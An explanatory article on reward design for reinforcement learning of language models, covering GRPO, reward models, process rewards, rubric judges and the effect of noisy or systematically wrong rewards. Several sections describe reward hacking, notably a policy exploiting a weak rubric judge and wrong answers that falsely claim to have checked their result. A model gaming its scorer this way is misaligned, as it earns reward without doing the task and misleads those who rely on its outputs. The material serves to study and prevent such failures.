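# Learned and verifiable rewards in reinforcement learning: detail, noise, drift, miscalibration and the cost of retraining

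## Scoring answers by program or by model

Reinforcement learning trains a language model on its own answers. The model answers a prompt, a scorer gives the answer a number called the reward, and an optimization algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make answers with high rewards more likely. The reward is the algorithm's only information about which answers are good. Researchers call the model being trained the policy, because training changes its probability distribution over possible answers to a prompt.

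A checker is a program that scores answers by a fixed rule, such as comparing a final number with a reference answer or running code against tests, and its score is called a verifiable reward. A learned reward is the score given by a second model, which has learned from examples what a good answer looks like. Learned rewards came into wide use first. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, date their use in language-model training to around 2022, as part of reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare pairs of answers and a model learns to predict their choices. Checkers became central with the reasoning models of late 2024 and early 2025, which write out long chains of thought before they answer. Lambert, in *Reasoning and Inference-Time Scaling*, counts OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 as the first successes of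 "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards", a term he and his co-authors coined in November 2024, between the two models' releases.

DeepSeek, a Chinese company, did not use learned rewards in the reasoning part of R1's training. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) briefly explains why, with an argument about error and upkeep that is relevant to any choice of scorer. Understanding the argument requires knowing what a score does inside a training step.

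### One training step

DeepSeek used an algorithm called Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which its researchers had introduced a year earlier in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). Take the training of R1-Zero, the version of the model that learned by reinforcement learning alone. Each step started from 32 questions. For every question the policy wrote 16 answers, sampled at random from its own distribution, so a step worked on 512 answers, each up to 32,768 tokens (word fragments) long at first and up to twice that later. A scorer gave each answer a reward r_i. The algorithm then compared that reward with the rewards of the other answers to the same question:

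A_i = (r_i − mean) / std

Here the mean and standard deviation are taken over the group of answers to one question. The advantage A_i is how much better answer i scored than the group's average.

If a group has four answers scored 1, 0, 0 and 1, the mean and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so the correct answers get an advantage of +1 and the wrong ones −1. If only one of the four were correct, the mean would be 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43. The correct answer would then get +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58, so a correct answer gets a larger advantage when correct answers are rarer in the group. If all four had the same score, every numerator would be zero and the question would contribute only the penalty term described below. Adding 10 to all four rewards, or doubling them, doesn't change the advantages, because the formula subtracts the group's mean and divides by its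 standard deviation.

The update then raises the probability of answers with a positive advantage and lowers that of the rest. When the scorer rates only whole answers, every token in an answer receives the same advantage, so a lucky guess in the middle of a correct solution is reinforced as much as the sound steps around it. The policy also changes as it trains on a batch. DeepSeek generated 8,192 answers at a time and split them into 16 mini-batches of 512, so the answers in the last mini-batch came from a policy 15 updates old. GRPO corrects for this by multiplying each advantage by the ratio of the answer's probability under the current policy to its probability under the policy that sampled it. Clipping this ratio limits how much a single batch can change the model.

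GRPO also avoids training a value model. The older standard method, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), trains one, usually about as large as the policy, to predict the reward an unfinished answer will earn, and measures advantages against that prediction. GRPO measures them against the group's mean reward instead. When a checker scores the answers, the policy is the only network being trained, whereas a reward model that needs retraining would add a second.

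### Checkers

Answer matching is the simplest rule. In Lambert's example, the prompt asks for the sum of all primes below 20. The model works through the problem and puts its final answer in a box, a convention from mathematical typesetting. A short pattern search then extracts the answer, and the reward is 1 if it equals 77 and 0 otherwise. The reasoning does not affect the score. For code, the checker runs the program against unit tests, which pair inputs with known outputs. For example, a function for Fibonacci numbers should return 55 for the tenth. Many set-ups give a reward of 1 if every test passes and 0 if any fails, though some give partial credit in proportion to the tests passed.

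Lambert and his co-authors first chose the name "ground truth" and later replaced it with "verifiable", which describes unit tests better. A programming task has many correct solutions and no single reference text, but unit tests can still check whether a solution is correct.

DeepSeek chose reasoning data that such rules could score. The company collected about 26,000 mathematics questions with a number, expression or equation as the answer, 22,000 multiple-choice science questions, 15,000 logic problems, and programming tasks from competitions and real bug reports. It left out mathematical proofs because their correctness is hard to determine. DeepSeek gave equal weight to the accuracy reward and a format reward for putting the reasoning between designated tags. Trained on these two rewards alone, R1-Zero improved from 15.6% to 77.9% on the 2024 AIME, an American high-school mathematics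 competition.

A checker still takes work to build and run. For one set of competition problems without public test cases, DeepSeek had an earlier model write programs that generate candidate tests, discarded the tests that known correct submissions failed, and kept those that caught known incorrect ones. Rule-based checks need no GPU memory for a model, but they are slow, and *DeepSeek-R1* describes a scheduler that hides the delay by running them in parallel with the other stages. Liu and colleagues list larger limits. A checker needs a problem with an accessible answer or specification, and many checkers return a single verdict at the end of a long chain of reasoning.

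### Learned rewards

The basic form is the reward model, a network that takes in a prompt and an answer and puts out a number. Builders usually start from a language model and replace its last layer, the one that predicts the next token, with one that produces a single score. The standard recipe for training it comes from *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's report on InstructGPT. Hired labelers ranked between four and nine answers to the same prompt, and every ranking broke down into pairs, from 6 pairs for four answers to 36 for nine. For each pair the model minimized the Bradley–Terry loss:

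loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

The function σ is the logistic curve, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The loss treats the gap between two rewards as the log odds that a labeler prefers one answer to the other. If the model scores the chosen answer 2 points higher, the implied probability that a labeler prefers it is 88%, and the loss is 0.13. If the scores are equal, the loss is 0.69, and if the rejected answer scores 2 points higher, the loss is 2.13. Training pushes the scores of chosen and rejected answers apart until the gaps fit the labelers' choices.

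The loss depends only on the difference between two answers' scores. A reward model that scored every answer 5 points higher would fit the comparisons equally well, so the zero point is arbitrary. OpenAI's team had to set it by shifting the scores so that the labelers' own demonstrations averaged 0. Disagreement among labelers also limits how well a model can fit the comparisons. The labelers who produced the InstructGPT training data agreed 72.6% of the time, and reward models trained on four groups of labelers predicted the preferences of a fifth group with 69.6% accuracy.

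Other kinds of labels need other losses. If each answer is labeled right or wrong, the model can be trained as an ordinary classifier, and its output is meant to be the probability that an answer is correct. If people rate the answers, the model can be trained to predict the rating.

An LLM judge is a language model prompted, and sometimes further trained, to grade answers. It needs no special output layer. It typically writes a critique that ends with a verdict, and a program extracts the reward from that verdict. Some judges are also given a reference answer. When selecting examples for a later round of supervised training, DeepSeek prompted its general model, DeepSeek-V3, with the question, the reference answer and the candidate answer, and permitted only the verdicts "correct" and "incorrect". Such a judge falls between scoring by program and scoring by model, because a trained model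 makes the comparison but the standard of correctness comes from outside it.

A process reward model scores the steps of an answer instead of only its end. Depending on the training labels, a step's score can indicate whether the step is correct or how likely it is to lead to a correct final answer. The algorithm in *DeepSeekMath* normalizes the step scores over the whole group of answers sampled for the same question. It then gives each token the sum of the normalized scores from its own step onward, so tokens in the same answer can have different advantages.

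Any of these scorers can replace the checker in the loop. If a reward model scored the four answers from the earlier example 0.9, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.8, the same formula would give advantages of about +1.15, −1.15, −0.82 and +0.82. The two correct answers now have different advantages, as do the two wrong ones. Whether these distinctions help depends on whether the answer scored 0.9 is better than the one scored 0.8.

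### The KL penalty

Most training objectives of this kind penalize the policy for moving away from a reference model, usually the policy as it stood before reinforcement learning began. The penalty is based on KL divergence, which measures how far the policy's distribution over answers has moved from the reference model's. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* subtracts β · log(π/π_ref) from the reward, where π is the answer's probability under the policy, π_ref is its probability under the reference model, and β sets the strength of the penalty. An answer twice as likely under the policy as under the reference model loses 0.69β. The penalty was meant to mitigate overoptimization, in which the learned reward keeps rising while true quality falls. GRPO moves the penalty from the reward to the loss so that it does not affect the calculation of advantages. *DeepSeekMath*,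 which trained against a learned reward, set β to 0.04, while R1-Zero, which was trained with checkers, used 0.001. DeepSeek also replaced R1-Zero's reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps, so the penalty limited recent movement rather than total distance from the starting model.

### The argument against learned rewards for reasoning

*DeepSeek-R1* states that DeepSeek used no neural reward models for reasoning tasks, whether to score outcomes or steps, for two reasons. In large-scale reinforcement learning, such models are open to reward hacking, where the policy exploits flaws in the scorer to gain reward without doing the task better. Retraining them also takes substantial compute and complicates the training pipeline. An appendix on failed attempts repeats both points about process reward models, which score steps, and adds that it is hard to define a step in general reasoning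 and hard to tell whether an intermediate step is correct. According to the appendix, these models are good at picking the best of several finished answers, but in large-scale training their advantages looked small compared with the extra computation.

DeepSeek's objection to neural reward models applies only to those that score reasoning without a reference answer. Where answers are short and well defined, it describes fixed rules and LLM judges that compare an answer with a reference as a robust defence against reward hacking.

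DeepSeek did train reward models for general requests, where no rule can settle what a good reply is. It trained one for helpfulness, on 66,000 pairs of answers that DeepSeek-V3 had compared, and another for safety, on 106,000 prompts with answers labelled safe or unsafe. The last round of reinforcement learning for R1 ran for 1,700 steps, and DeepSeek used the preference-based rewards only in the final 400, because longer exposure led to reward hacking in its own tests. According to *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026), the later DeepSeek-V4 also uses a model to score tasks that are hard to verify, in this case a generative reward model, the same kind of scorer as an LLM judge.

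Written out with the steps that DeepSeek left unstated, the case runs as follows.

1. A learned reward carries more detail than a checker's verdict: it can grade partial success, single steps and open-ended work.
2. It makes errors that the policy can exploit.
3. Its scores are miscalibrated, so that of the answers it scores 0.8, the share that is correct may be far from 80%.
4. It drifts: as training changes the policy, the policy's answers grow unlike those from which the reward model learned, and its accuracy falls.
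5. Repair is expensive, in labels, compute and engineering effort.
6. Therefore, where a checker exists, use the checker.

DeepSeek itself raises exploitable error and the expense of retraining. Extra detail is the usual argument for learned rewards, and any argument against them has to outweigh it. Drift is implicit in DeepSeek's mention of retraining. *DeepSeekMath* had already warned that an old reward model may no longer suffice for the current policy, and it tried retraining the reward model during the run. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) describes the same problem more generally, as a model having to extrapolate ever further from its training data. Miscalibration is not part of DeepSeek's reasoning, but it belongs in the list because the advantage formula uses the size of the gaps between scores as well as their order.

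The case for checkers over reward models depends heavily on the cost of retraining. If training a new reward model cost almost nothing, a team could retrain as often as needed to correct exploitation and drift. The preference for checkers would then have to be justified by any errors that remained in an up-to-date reward model.

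## What makes a reward signal richer

A learned reward can give more information than a checker's verdict in three ways. First, it can give partial credit. If an answer sets up a physics problem correctly but drops a minus sign in the last line, an answer-matching program gives it 0, while a judge model might give it 0.6. Second, it can locate errors more precisely. If a ten-step derivation divides by zero at step seven, the reward can penalize that step without penalizing the six correct steps before it. Third, it can cover tasks that no program can check, such as advising a patient who has just started a new medicine.

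A reward signal can have one of these advantages without the others. A checker that gives credit for each unit test passed has several grades without a learned model. A judge that only accepts or rejects essays can score work that a checker can't, but it has no more grades than a pass/fail checker.

### More grades

Information theory puts a ceiling on what a verdict can convey. If the policy solves a problem with probability p, a pass/fail reward carries on average

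H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits. The maximum is 1 bit, at p = 0.5, and that one bit has to serve for an answer that may run to tens of thousands of tokens. At a success rate of 2% the figure falls to 0.14 bits, because nearly every verdict is the failure that anyone would have predicted. A score with eleven grades from 0 to 1 could carry up to 3.5 bits.

The effect on training is worse than the average success rate suggests, because GRPO learns only from differences in reward within a group. With eight answers per question and a 2% success rate, the chance that all eight fail is 0.98⁸, or 85%. Such a group yields no gradient apart from the KL penalty's, so the compute used to generate its answers is wasted. Groups of 16, the size DeepSeek used, would still fail entirely 72% of the time and would take twice as much compute to generate.

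If a judge scores the same failed group, it might rate all eight answers as poor but give four of them 0.10 and the other four 0.11. The mean is then 0.105 and the standard deviation is 0.005, so the four higher-scored answers get an advantage of +1 and the other four get −1. A checker would produce the same advantages if half the answers were correct. If the judge gives 0.11 to one answer and 0.10 to the other seven, that one answer gets +2.65, the same as the only correct answer in a group of eight scored by a checker. Dividing by the standard deviation removes the information that the judge found little difference between the answers.

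Whether the update helps depends on why some answers scored 0.01 higher. The answers that scored 0.11 may have found the right equation and then made an arithmetic mistake. Training would then make the right equation more common, and the policy might soon write an occasional fully correct solution. But if the judge gave the extra 0.01 for length or a confident tone, an equally large update makes the policy's answers longer or more confident in tone.

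A short calculation makes this precise. Let z_i be the true quality of answer i, standardized within the group in the same way as the rewards. If the answers differ in quality at all, then

(1/n) Σ A_i z_i = ρ

where n is the number of answers and ρ is the correlation between the judge's scores and true quality within the group. The mean square of the advantages is always 1, however small the gaps between the scores were. So every group with any differences pushes on the policy about equally hard, and ρ measures how far the push points towards better answers. At 0.9 nearly all of it does. At 0 the judge has added noise, and below 0 the update favours worse answers.

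Extra grades therefore help only to the extent that they track true quality among answers to the same question. A judge can be good at telling strong answers from hopeless ones across a whole dataset and still have a ρ near zero within a group of eight failed answers.

### Accuracy and reward variance

Correct ranking isn't enough either. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a reward model's accuracy from its reward variance. Accuracy is the share of answer pairs that the model puts in the right order. Reward variance is the variance of its scores over the answers that the current policy tends to write for a prompt. A model can rank every pair correctly and still have low reward variance if its scores are close together.

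Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount grows at least in proportion to the average reward variance to the power −1/3. If the variance is 1,000 times smaller, this lower bound on training time is ten times higher. A policy gradient is built from differences in score between likely answers, so it almost vanishes when those answers all score nearly the same. They also show that the gradient's higher derivatives shrink, so it cannot quickly recover.

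A second theorem shows that for any starting policy, there is a perfectly accurate reward model under which improvement takes arbitrarily long, and an almost completely inaccurate one under which it is fast. The accurate model ranks every answer correctly but gives nearly equal scores to all the answers the policy is likely to write. The inaccurate one ranks nearly all answers in the wrong order but scores one good answer far above the rest, so the policy moves towards it quickly. The proof assumes exact gradients and a simplified policy with a separate adjustable number for every possible answer.

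Training on hard problems can be slow even with a checker that never makes a mistake, because the rewards vary little. The variance of a pass/fail reward is p(1 − p), where p is the success rate, so it falls from 0.25 at a 50% success rate to about 0.02 at 2%.

To test the theory, Razin and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B, a small open language model, and used ArmoRM, a strong published reward model, as the ground truth. They trained five reward models on different mixtures of data and made a sixth by compressing ArmoRM's scores without changing their order. The sixth was therefore perfectly accurate, but its variance was only 0.111. The other five ranked 59% to 66% of the policy's own answer pairs correctly, with variances from 0.314 to 0.630. True reward rose much more slowly with the sixth model than with the other five. For the first couple of epochs (passes through the prompts), one of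 those five even raised true reward more than ArmoRM itself, whose variance was 0.256.

After one epoch, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own answers. These figures come from a handful of scorers, one of which Razin and colleagues built to be accurate but have low reward variance, so the negative correlation with accuracy is not a general rule. An average of variance and accuracy predicted the gain best, with a correlation of 0.94. Accuracy mattered more as training went on. When the policy was trained on a learned reward, the true reward levelled off sooner and could fall as the policy began to exploit the learned reward's errors.

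These runs used the RLOO algorithm, which compares each answer's reward with the mean of the others but does not divide by the standard deviation. GRPO does divide by it, which should undo much of the slowdown in any group whose rewards differ, but also enlarges noise by the same factor. Razin and colleagues nevertheless say their conclusions also apply to GRPO.

Reward variance depends on both the reward model and the policy, since the same reward model can give widely spread scores to one policy's answers and very similar scores to another's. Razin and colleagues tested four public reward models on several Pythia and Llama policies and found that the best choice changed with the policy. One of the four had the highest variance for every policy, and training on it produced the largest rise in its own reward, but it was inaccurate, and the true reward did not rise to match.

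### Finer location

Process reward models are meant to show where a solution goes wrong, and most of the effort of building them goes into labelling the steps. People can mark each step as right or wrong. *Free Process Rewards Without Process Labels* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes an automatic alternative, which is to stop a solution after a step, let a language model finish it several times, and check the final answers. If three of eight continuations succeed, a soft label gives the step 3/8. A hard label gives it 1, since at least one continuation succeeded. A drop between consecutive soft labels shows which step did harm. If the success rate is 6/8 before a step and 2/8 after it, the step lowered the chance of success by 50 percentage points.

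Labeling a ten-step solution with eight continuations per step requires 80 further generations. The labels are also noisy. A hard label marks a bad step as good if one continuation happens to recover from it, and a soft label scores a sound step too low if the model that continues it is too weak to finish the problem.

Yuan and colleagues derive step rewards from outcome labels alone. They write the reward of a whole answer y as

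r(y) = β log [π_φ(y) / π_ref(y)]

where π_φ is a language model under training as a reward model (it is not the policy), π_ref is a frozen reference model, and β is a scale factor. In the simplest version, training raises σ(r(y)) for correct answers and lowers it for incorrect ones, so a checker's verdicts suffice as labels.

A language model's probability for an answer is the product of its probabilities for the successive tokens. The logarithm turns the product into a sum, so r(y) splits into one term per token:

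r(y) = Σ_t β log [π_φ(y_t | y_<t) / π_ref(y_t | y_<t)]

A step's reward is the sum of the terms within it. With β = 0.05, the value used in the experiments, a step gets a reward of 0.05 × ln 4, or about 0.07, if π_φ gives it four times the probability that the reference model does. A step with half the reference model's probability gets about −0.03.

So far this is only a way of dividing up a total. Its meaning comes from an identity. Let q_t be the sum of the terms up to step t, let the reference model complete the unfinished answer in every possible way, and average exp(r(y)/β) over the completions. By definition exp(r(y)/β) equals π_φ(y)/π_ref(y). Weighting each completion by its probability under π_ref cancels the denominator for everything after step t, and the probabilities that π_φ gives to all the completions add up to 1. Only the ratio for the part already written remains:

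β log E[exp(r(y)/β)] = β log [π_φ(y_≤t) / π_ref(y_≤t)] = q_t

So q_t is a kind of average of the final rewards still reachable after step t, weighted towards the better completions. The reward for step t is q_t − q_(t−1), the change that the step makes to this average. For very large β, q_t approaches the ordinary mean, which corresponds to the soft label, and as β goes to zero it approaches the maximum, which corresponds to the hard label.

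Yuan and colleagues trained implicit process reward models on 33,000 mathematics problems with eight solutions each, then used them to pick the best of 4, 16 or 64 solutions generated by three other language models. The best variant averaged 50.4% accuracy, compared with 47.8% for a conventional process reward model trained on labels from sampled continuations. A variant trained as a plain classifier scored 48.4% and used about a thirty-ninth of the conventional model's compute for data and training. Adding step labels to an implicit model did not improve its accuracy further.

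This is good evidence about cost but weaker evidence about location. Picking among finished answers is the one job that DeepSeek already thought suited process reward models well. Much of the benefit also came without any reward training. The three language models averaged 39.1% on their own, and selecting solutions by the raw probabilities of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an ordinary chat model, raised the average to 45.8%.

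Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026) raise a more basic objection in *Unleashing Implicit Rewards*, that training on outcomes fixes the total reward but leaves its division among the steps "weakly identified". Suppose a correct two-step answer should have a total reward of 2. Step rewards of 3 and −1 fit the label as well as 1 and 1 do, although they penalize a sound step. The identity above does not resolve this ambiguity, because it ties q_t to the rewards the model would assign to all possible completions, and training has tested only a few of those against a label. The model can therefore reward formatting habits that happen to accompany success.

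The remedy is to train the score of every unfinished prefix directly on the eventual outcome, so that the model learns how often similar beginnings lead to success. On ProcessBench, a test of finding the step at which a solution goes wrong, this raised the F1 score of a model with 0.6 billion parameters from 25.4 to 39.1. (F1 accounts for both missed errors and false alarms, and a perfect score is 100.) This is a large improvement, but the model still often misses the faulty step or flags a correct one. The section on calibration covers whether step scores are calibrated on hard problems.

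Rewarding smaller units is not always better. In *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained agents that act in an environment over many turns, and treated each turn's reasoning and action as one step. They argue that rewards for single tokens add too much variance over long episodes. They calculated each action's advantage by adding a weighted advantage for that step to the advantage of the whole episode. On WebShop, a simulated online store where the agent must find and buy a specified product, RLOO reached a success rate of 77.4% with outcome rewards alone and 86.5% with the step rewards added. PRIME, which scores tokens with an implicit reward model and retrains that model during the run, reached 81.5%. The step rewards were learned from labels based on the environment's own outcomes, so the learned reward here depended on a verifiable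 one and supplemented it.

### Step credit from grouped outcomes

A checker can provide some credit for individual steps without separate step rewards. GRPO gives every token in one answer the same advantage, but Sullivan and Koller (2026) point out in *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model* that when answers in a group begin with the same words, the update acts on the shared opening once for each of those answers, so their advantages add up there.

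Suppose GRPO samples four answers with rewards 1, 1, 0 and 0, which give advantages of +1, +1, −1 and −1, and the first three answers share an opening. The opening receives a total of +1 +1 −1 = +1, or +1/3 per answer. Two of those three answers were correct, and a process reward model that scored the opening at 2/3 would give it the same advantage, since (2/3 − 1/2)/0.5 = 1/3. In effect, GRPO treats the three answers as sampled continuations of the opening and uses the fraction that are correct as a soft label for it.

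Sullivan and Koller prove that the two training objectives are equal under certain conditions:

- Some answers in the group share an opening, token for token. Without this the equality still holds but has no content, because each "step" is then a whole answer.
- The loss gives every token in the group the same weight. The original GRPO averages within each answer first, so the same opening counts for less in a longer answer.
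- The policy makes one update per batch, which keeps clipping from taking effect. R1-Zero's training made several, so there the equivalence is at best approximate.

Shared openings were common. In a run with a 1.5-billion-parameter model and groups of six, all but 12 of 6,700 groups (99.8%) had the overlap needed for step credit, and in groups of 36 there was always some. This overlap can be slight, because a group counts if just two of its answers share a single distinguishing token at the start. The shared portion grew during training as the model's answers became more alike. But these answers had at most 4,096 tokens, and the shared portion is likely to be a smaller fraction of longer and more varied reasoning.

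Once an answer diverges from the others in its group, each of its remaining tokens receives only that answer's outcome as a reward, so the rewards don't show where a later error occurred. A group in which every answer fails still provides no training signal, because the implied step rewards are all equal too. Learned step rewards can therefore add the most on long solutions and on problems that the policy rarely solves.

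The credit GRPO gives to shared openings can also be misdirected. If one of three answers with a common opening is correct, and more than a third of the other answers in the group are correct, GRPO makes the opening less likely, even in the correct answer. The effect is three times as strong because three answers share the opening. Sullivan and Koller remove this multiplication by dividing each token's loss by the number of answers that share it. For the 1.5-billion-parameter model, this raised average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks from 48.4% to 55.8% without a KL penalty and from 53.9% to 57.4% with one. For a 1-billion-parameter model, the averages changed by less than two points, and one fell slightly. Both models are small, and the uncertainty on individual benchmarks reaches nine points, but the correction takes almost no compute and needs no reward model.

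### Wider coverage

Where no checker exists, the comparison is between one learned reward and another. A popular form is the rubric, a list of weighted criteria written for a particular prompt. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, define the reward as

r = Σ w_j c_j / Σ w_j

where c_j is 1 if an LLM judge finds criterion j satisfied and 0 otherwise, and w_j is the criterion's weight. A checker is the special case of a single criterion that a program can test.

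The question in one medical prompt is how much sodium bicarbonate to give a 65 kg patient with severe acidosis in the first four hours. A standard formula gives 780 milliequivalents (mEq), but the safe course is to start with about 150. Giving the formula and recommending 150 mEq are the two essential criteria, weighted 1.0 each. Explaining the partial dose, showing the worked steps and quoting the patient's measurements are important criteria, weighted 0.7 each. Interpreting the measurements is optional (0.3), and warning against overcorrection has a weight of 0.9, so the weights total 5.3. An answer that applies the formula, quotes the measurements and recommends all 780 mEq at once gets 1.7 of the 5.3, a score of 0.32. An answer that recommends 150 mEq and includes only the formula, the reason for a partial dose and the warning scores 0.68.

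Gunjal and colleagues trained the language model Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO, using GPT-4o-mini as the judge. In one set of runs, they trained on about 3,500 prompts from HealthBench, a collection of clinical conversations with grading criteria written by physicians, and tested on 1,000 others. In the rubric runs below, the judge gave each response one overall score based on the whole rubric. This worked better in their main comparison than using a formula to add up scores for the individual criteria.

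| Reward during training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Judge's score from 1 to 10 | 23.9% |
| Judge's score, given a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubric written by a model without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric written by people | 34.8% |
| Rubric written by a model from a reference answer | 35.9% |

The best rubric reward beat the plain judge by 12 points, but giving the judge a reference answer without a rubric was enough to gain nearly 8 points. Much of the improvement therefore came from telling the judge what a correct answer contains. HealthBench also grades with rubrics, which favours policies trained on rubrics, so GPQA-Diamond, a set of multiple-choice science questions, is a fairer test. On GPQA-Diamond, the rubric-trained policy scored up to 7% higher, in relative terms, than one trained on the plain judge's scores.

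A follow-up from the same company, Scale AI, again uses GPT-4o-mini as the weak judge. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained one policy against it and another against a stronger judge, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three frontier models checked both judges' verdicts. On medical answers written before training, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of criteria and GPT-OSS-120B on 92%.

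The gap widened during training. Every 25 steps, Mahmoud and colleagues measured the share, by weight, of the training judge's newly credited criteria that all three panel members rejected. This share rose from 39% to 65% with the weak judge in medicine, but stayed between 15% and 21% with the strong judge. The policy trained on the weak judge reached its best HealthBench score, 0.293, at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450. The policy trained on the strong judge was still improving at its last checkpoint, where it scored 0.316.

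The most common mistake, a third of all cases, was to mark a criterion as met when it required two things and the answer contained only one. Both judges made the same kinds of mistakes in nearly the same proportions, but the weak judge made about seven times as many. *MetaRubric* (2026) describes a closely related failure, "Vacuous Credit", in which an answer scores high on a criterion although it lacks the required information or action. Its remedy combines explicit checks for the required content with rubrics that change during training, and it outperformed fixed rubrics on medical tasks.

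A better judge does not make up for an incomplete rubric. Even when the policy was trained with the strong judge, frontier models rated its answers above those of the model before training only if they graded with the rubric. Without the rubric, they rated the earlier model's answers higher. The trained policy's answers had become more complete, as the criteria required, but less accurate, less concise and less relevant. Most of the criteria rewarded an answer for including something, and a longer answer with more claims satisfies more of them.

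Rubrics can also work alongside checkers. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes an experiment that used verifiable rewards for problems with a definite answer and rubrics for open-ended questions. The combination produced better results than either alone. The survey also describes rubrics for mathematics that penalize spurious steps even when a checker would accept the final answer.

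## Random, systematic and exploitable errors in rewards

Checkers and learned rewards both make mistakes. Two scorers with the same error rate can have opposite effects on training, depending on which answers they get wrong.

An error is random if its probability depends only on whether the answer is right or wrong. Suppose a judge accepts a tenth of all wrong answers by chance. The accepted answers are then a random sample of the wrong ones, so rewarding them favours no particular kind of mistake, and the effects largely cancel over many updates.

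An error is systematic if it depends on some feature of the answer. A judge may score longer answers higher at equal quality, or a checker may reject 45° when the reference answer is π/4. These errors don't cancel out, because every update pushes the same way, towards longer answers or towards radians. Using radians does no harm, but the added length may make the answers worse.

A systematic error is exploitable if the policy sometimes writes bad answers that earn the undeserved reward. This depends on the policy as well as the scorer, since GRPO reinforces only answers that the policy has sampled. A run that scores 512 answers per step for 10,000 steps scores about 5 million answers. If the policy writes a string that triggers the error once in 100 million answers, the string has about a 5% chance of appearing during the run. If the policy writes it once in 10,000 answers, it appears about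 every 20 steps, and each undeserved reward makes it more frequent. An error that the policy is very unlikely to trigger at the start can become exploitable later, because training changes what the policy writes.

### The gap in expected reward

Two rates describe a scorer that only accepts or rejects. The true positive rate (TPR, also called recall) is the share of right answers that it accepts, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of wrong answers that it accepts. If acceptance earns a reward of 1 and rejection 0, a right answer earns TPR on average and a wrong answer earns FPR. The gap between them is

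J = TPR − FPR

Statisticians call this Youden's index. It is 1 for a perfect scorer, 0 for one that accepts correct and wrong answers at the same rate, and negative for one that accepts wrong answers at a higher rate.

Two hypothetical scorers grade answers from a policy that solves a set of hard problems 5% of the time. Of every 1,000 answers, 50 are right and 950 are wrong.

| | Checker | Judge |
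|---|---|---|
| TPR | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| FPR | 0.005 | 0.10 |
| J | 0.855 | 0.82 |
| Right answers rewarded | 43 | 46 |
| Wrong answers rewarded | about 5 | 95 |
| Share of rewarded answers that are right | 90% | 33% |

The two values of J are close, but two-thirds of the answers the judge rewards are wrong, because wrong answers outnumber right ones by 19 to 1 and the judge accepts a tenth of them. At a success rate of 50%, 90% of the same judge's rewards would go to right answers.

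If the errors are random, the policy can still learn from this judge. In a large group, GRPO's formula gives right answers an average advantage of +2.24 and wrong answers −0.12. The difference between these averages is J/σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. It is 2.4 for the judge and 4.0 for the checker. The judge's false positives increase σ, which weakens the signal, so at first the policy learns about 59% as fast from the judge as from the checker.

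The outcome changes if the 95 false positives share a pattern. Suppose a tenth of the wrong answers end with a claim to have checked the result, and the judge accepts all of these and rejects every other wrong answer. Its FPR is still 0.10 and J is still 0.82. But a wrong answer with the claim now always earns 1, more than the 0.92 that a right answer earns on average.

In a simple model, each update multiplies the probability of every kind of answer by a factor that grows exponentially with its average reward, then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. Accuracy climbs from 5% towards 100% with random errors, but with the shared pattern it climbs to about 25% and then falls towards zero. At first, right answers and wrong answers with the claim both displace the other wrong answers. Once those have nearly gone, the wrong answers with the claim displace the right ones, because they receive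 slightly more reward. When accuracy peaks, 92% of the remaining wrong answers contain the claim, so FPR equals TPR and J has fallen from 0.82 to 0. Measuring J before training would not have distinguished the two cases.

### Learning and unlearning around J = 0

The turning point at J = 0 is a general result. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derived an equation for how the share of wrong answers, p, changes when GRPO trains on noisy verdicts. In the simplest case, with one kind of right answer and one kind of wrong answer, it is

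dp/dt = −η (J/σ) p² (1 − p)²

where η is the learning rate. Everything on the right apart from J is positive, so the sign of J alone decides the direction. If J is above 0, the share of wrong answers shrinks towards zero. If J is exactly 0, the average update does nothing. If J is below 0, wrong answers take over. Rad and colleagues call this a phase transition, because a small change in the scorer around J = 0 reverses the outcome of training.

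As long as J stays positive, the equation reaches the same end point with noisy rewards as with perfect ones, only more slowly. Rad and colleagues summarize this as "rate, not fate", and estimate that training needs roughly twice as many steps at J = 0.5. A KL penalty makes the change at J = 0 less abrupt. The share of wrong answers then settles between the reference model's share and zero if J is positive, or between the reference model's share and 100% if J is negative.

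To test the equation, they trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open language model, on about 10,000 Python problems with unit tests, and randomly flipped the test verdicts at chosen rates. They ran each setting five times, with two passes through the data per run and no KL penalty. Before training, the model solved about 12.8% of 594 held-out problems on the first attempt.

| FPR | False negative rate (1 − TPR) | J | Solved after training |
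|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 0 | 0.70 | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 0.70 | 0 | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 13.4% |
| 0.60 | 0.50 | −0.1 | 0.16% |

The reversal occurs where the equation predicts. At J = −0.1, the model lost almost all its ability to solve the problems. Truncated answers may have made the drop larger, because the training software gave over-long answers a reward of zero even when they might have been right, which pushed the real J below −0.1.

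After two passes, the noisy runs were still behind the clean one, so the table does not confirm that noise leaves final performance unchanged. Rad and colleagues leave open where the noisy runs would have ended with more training.

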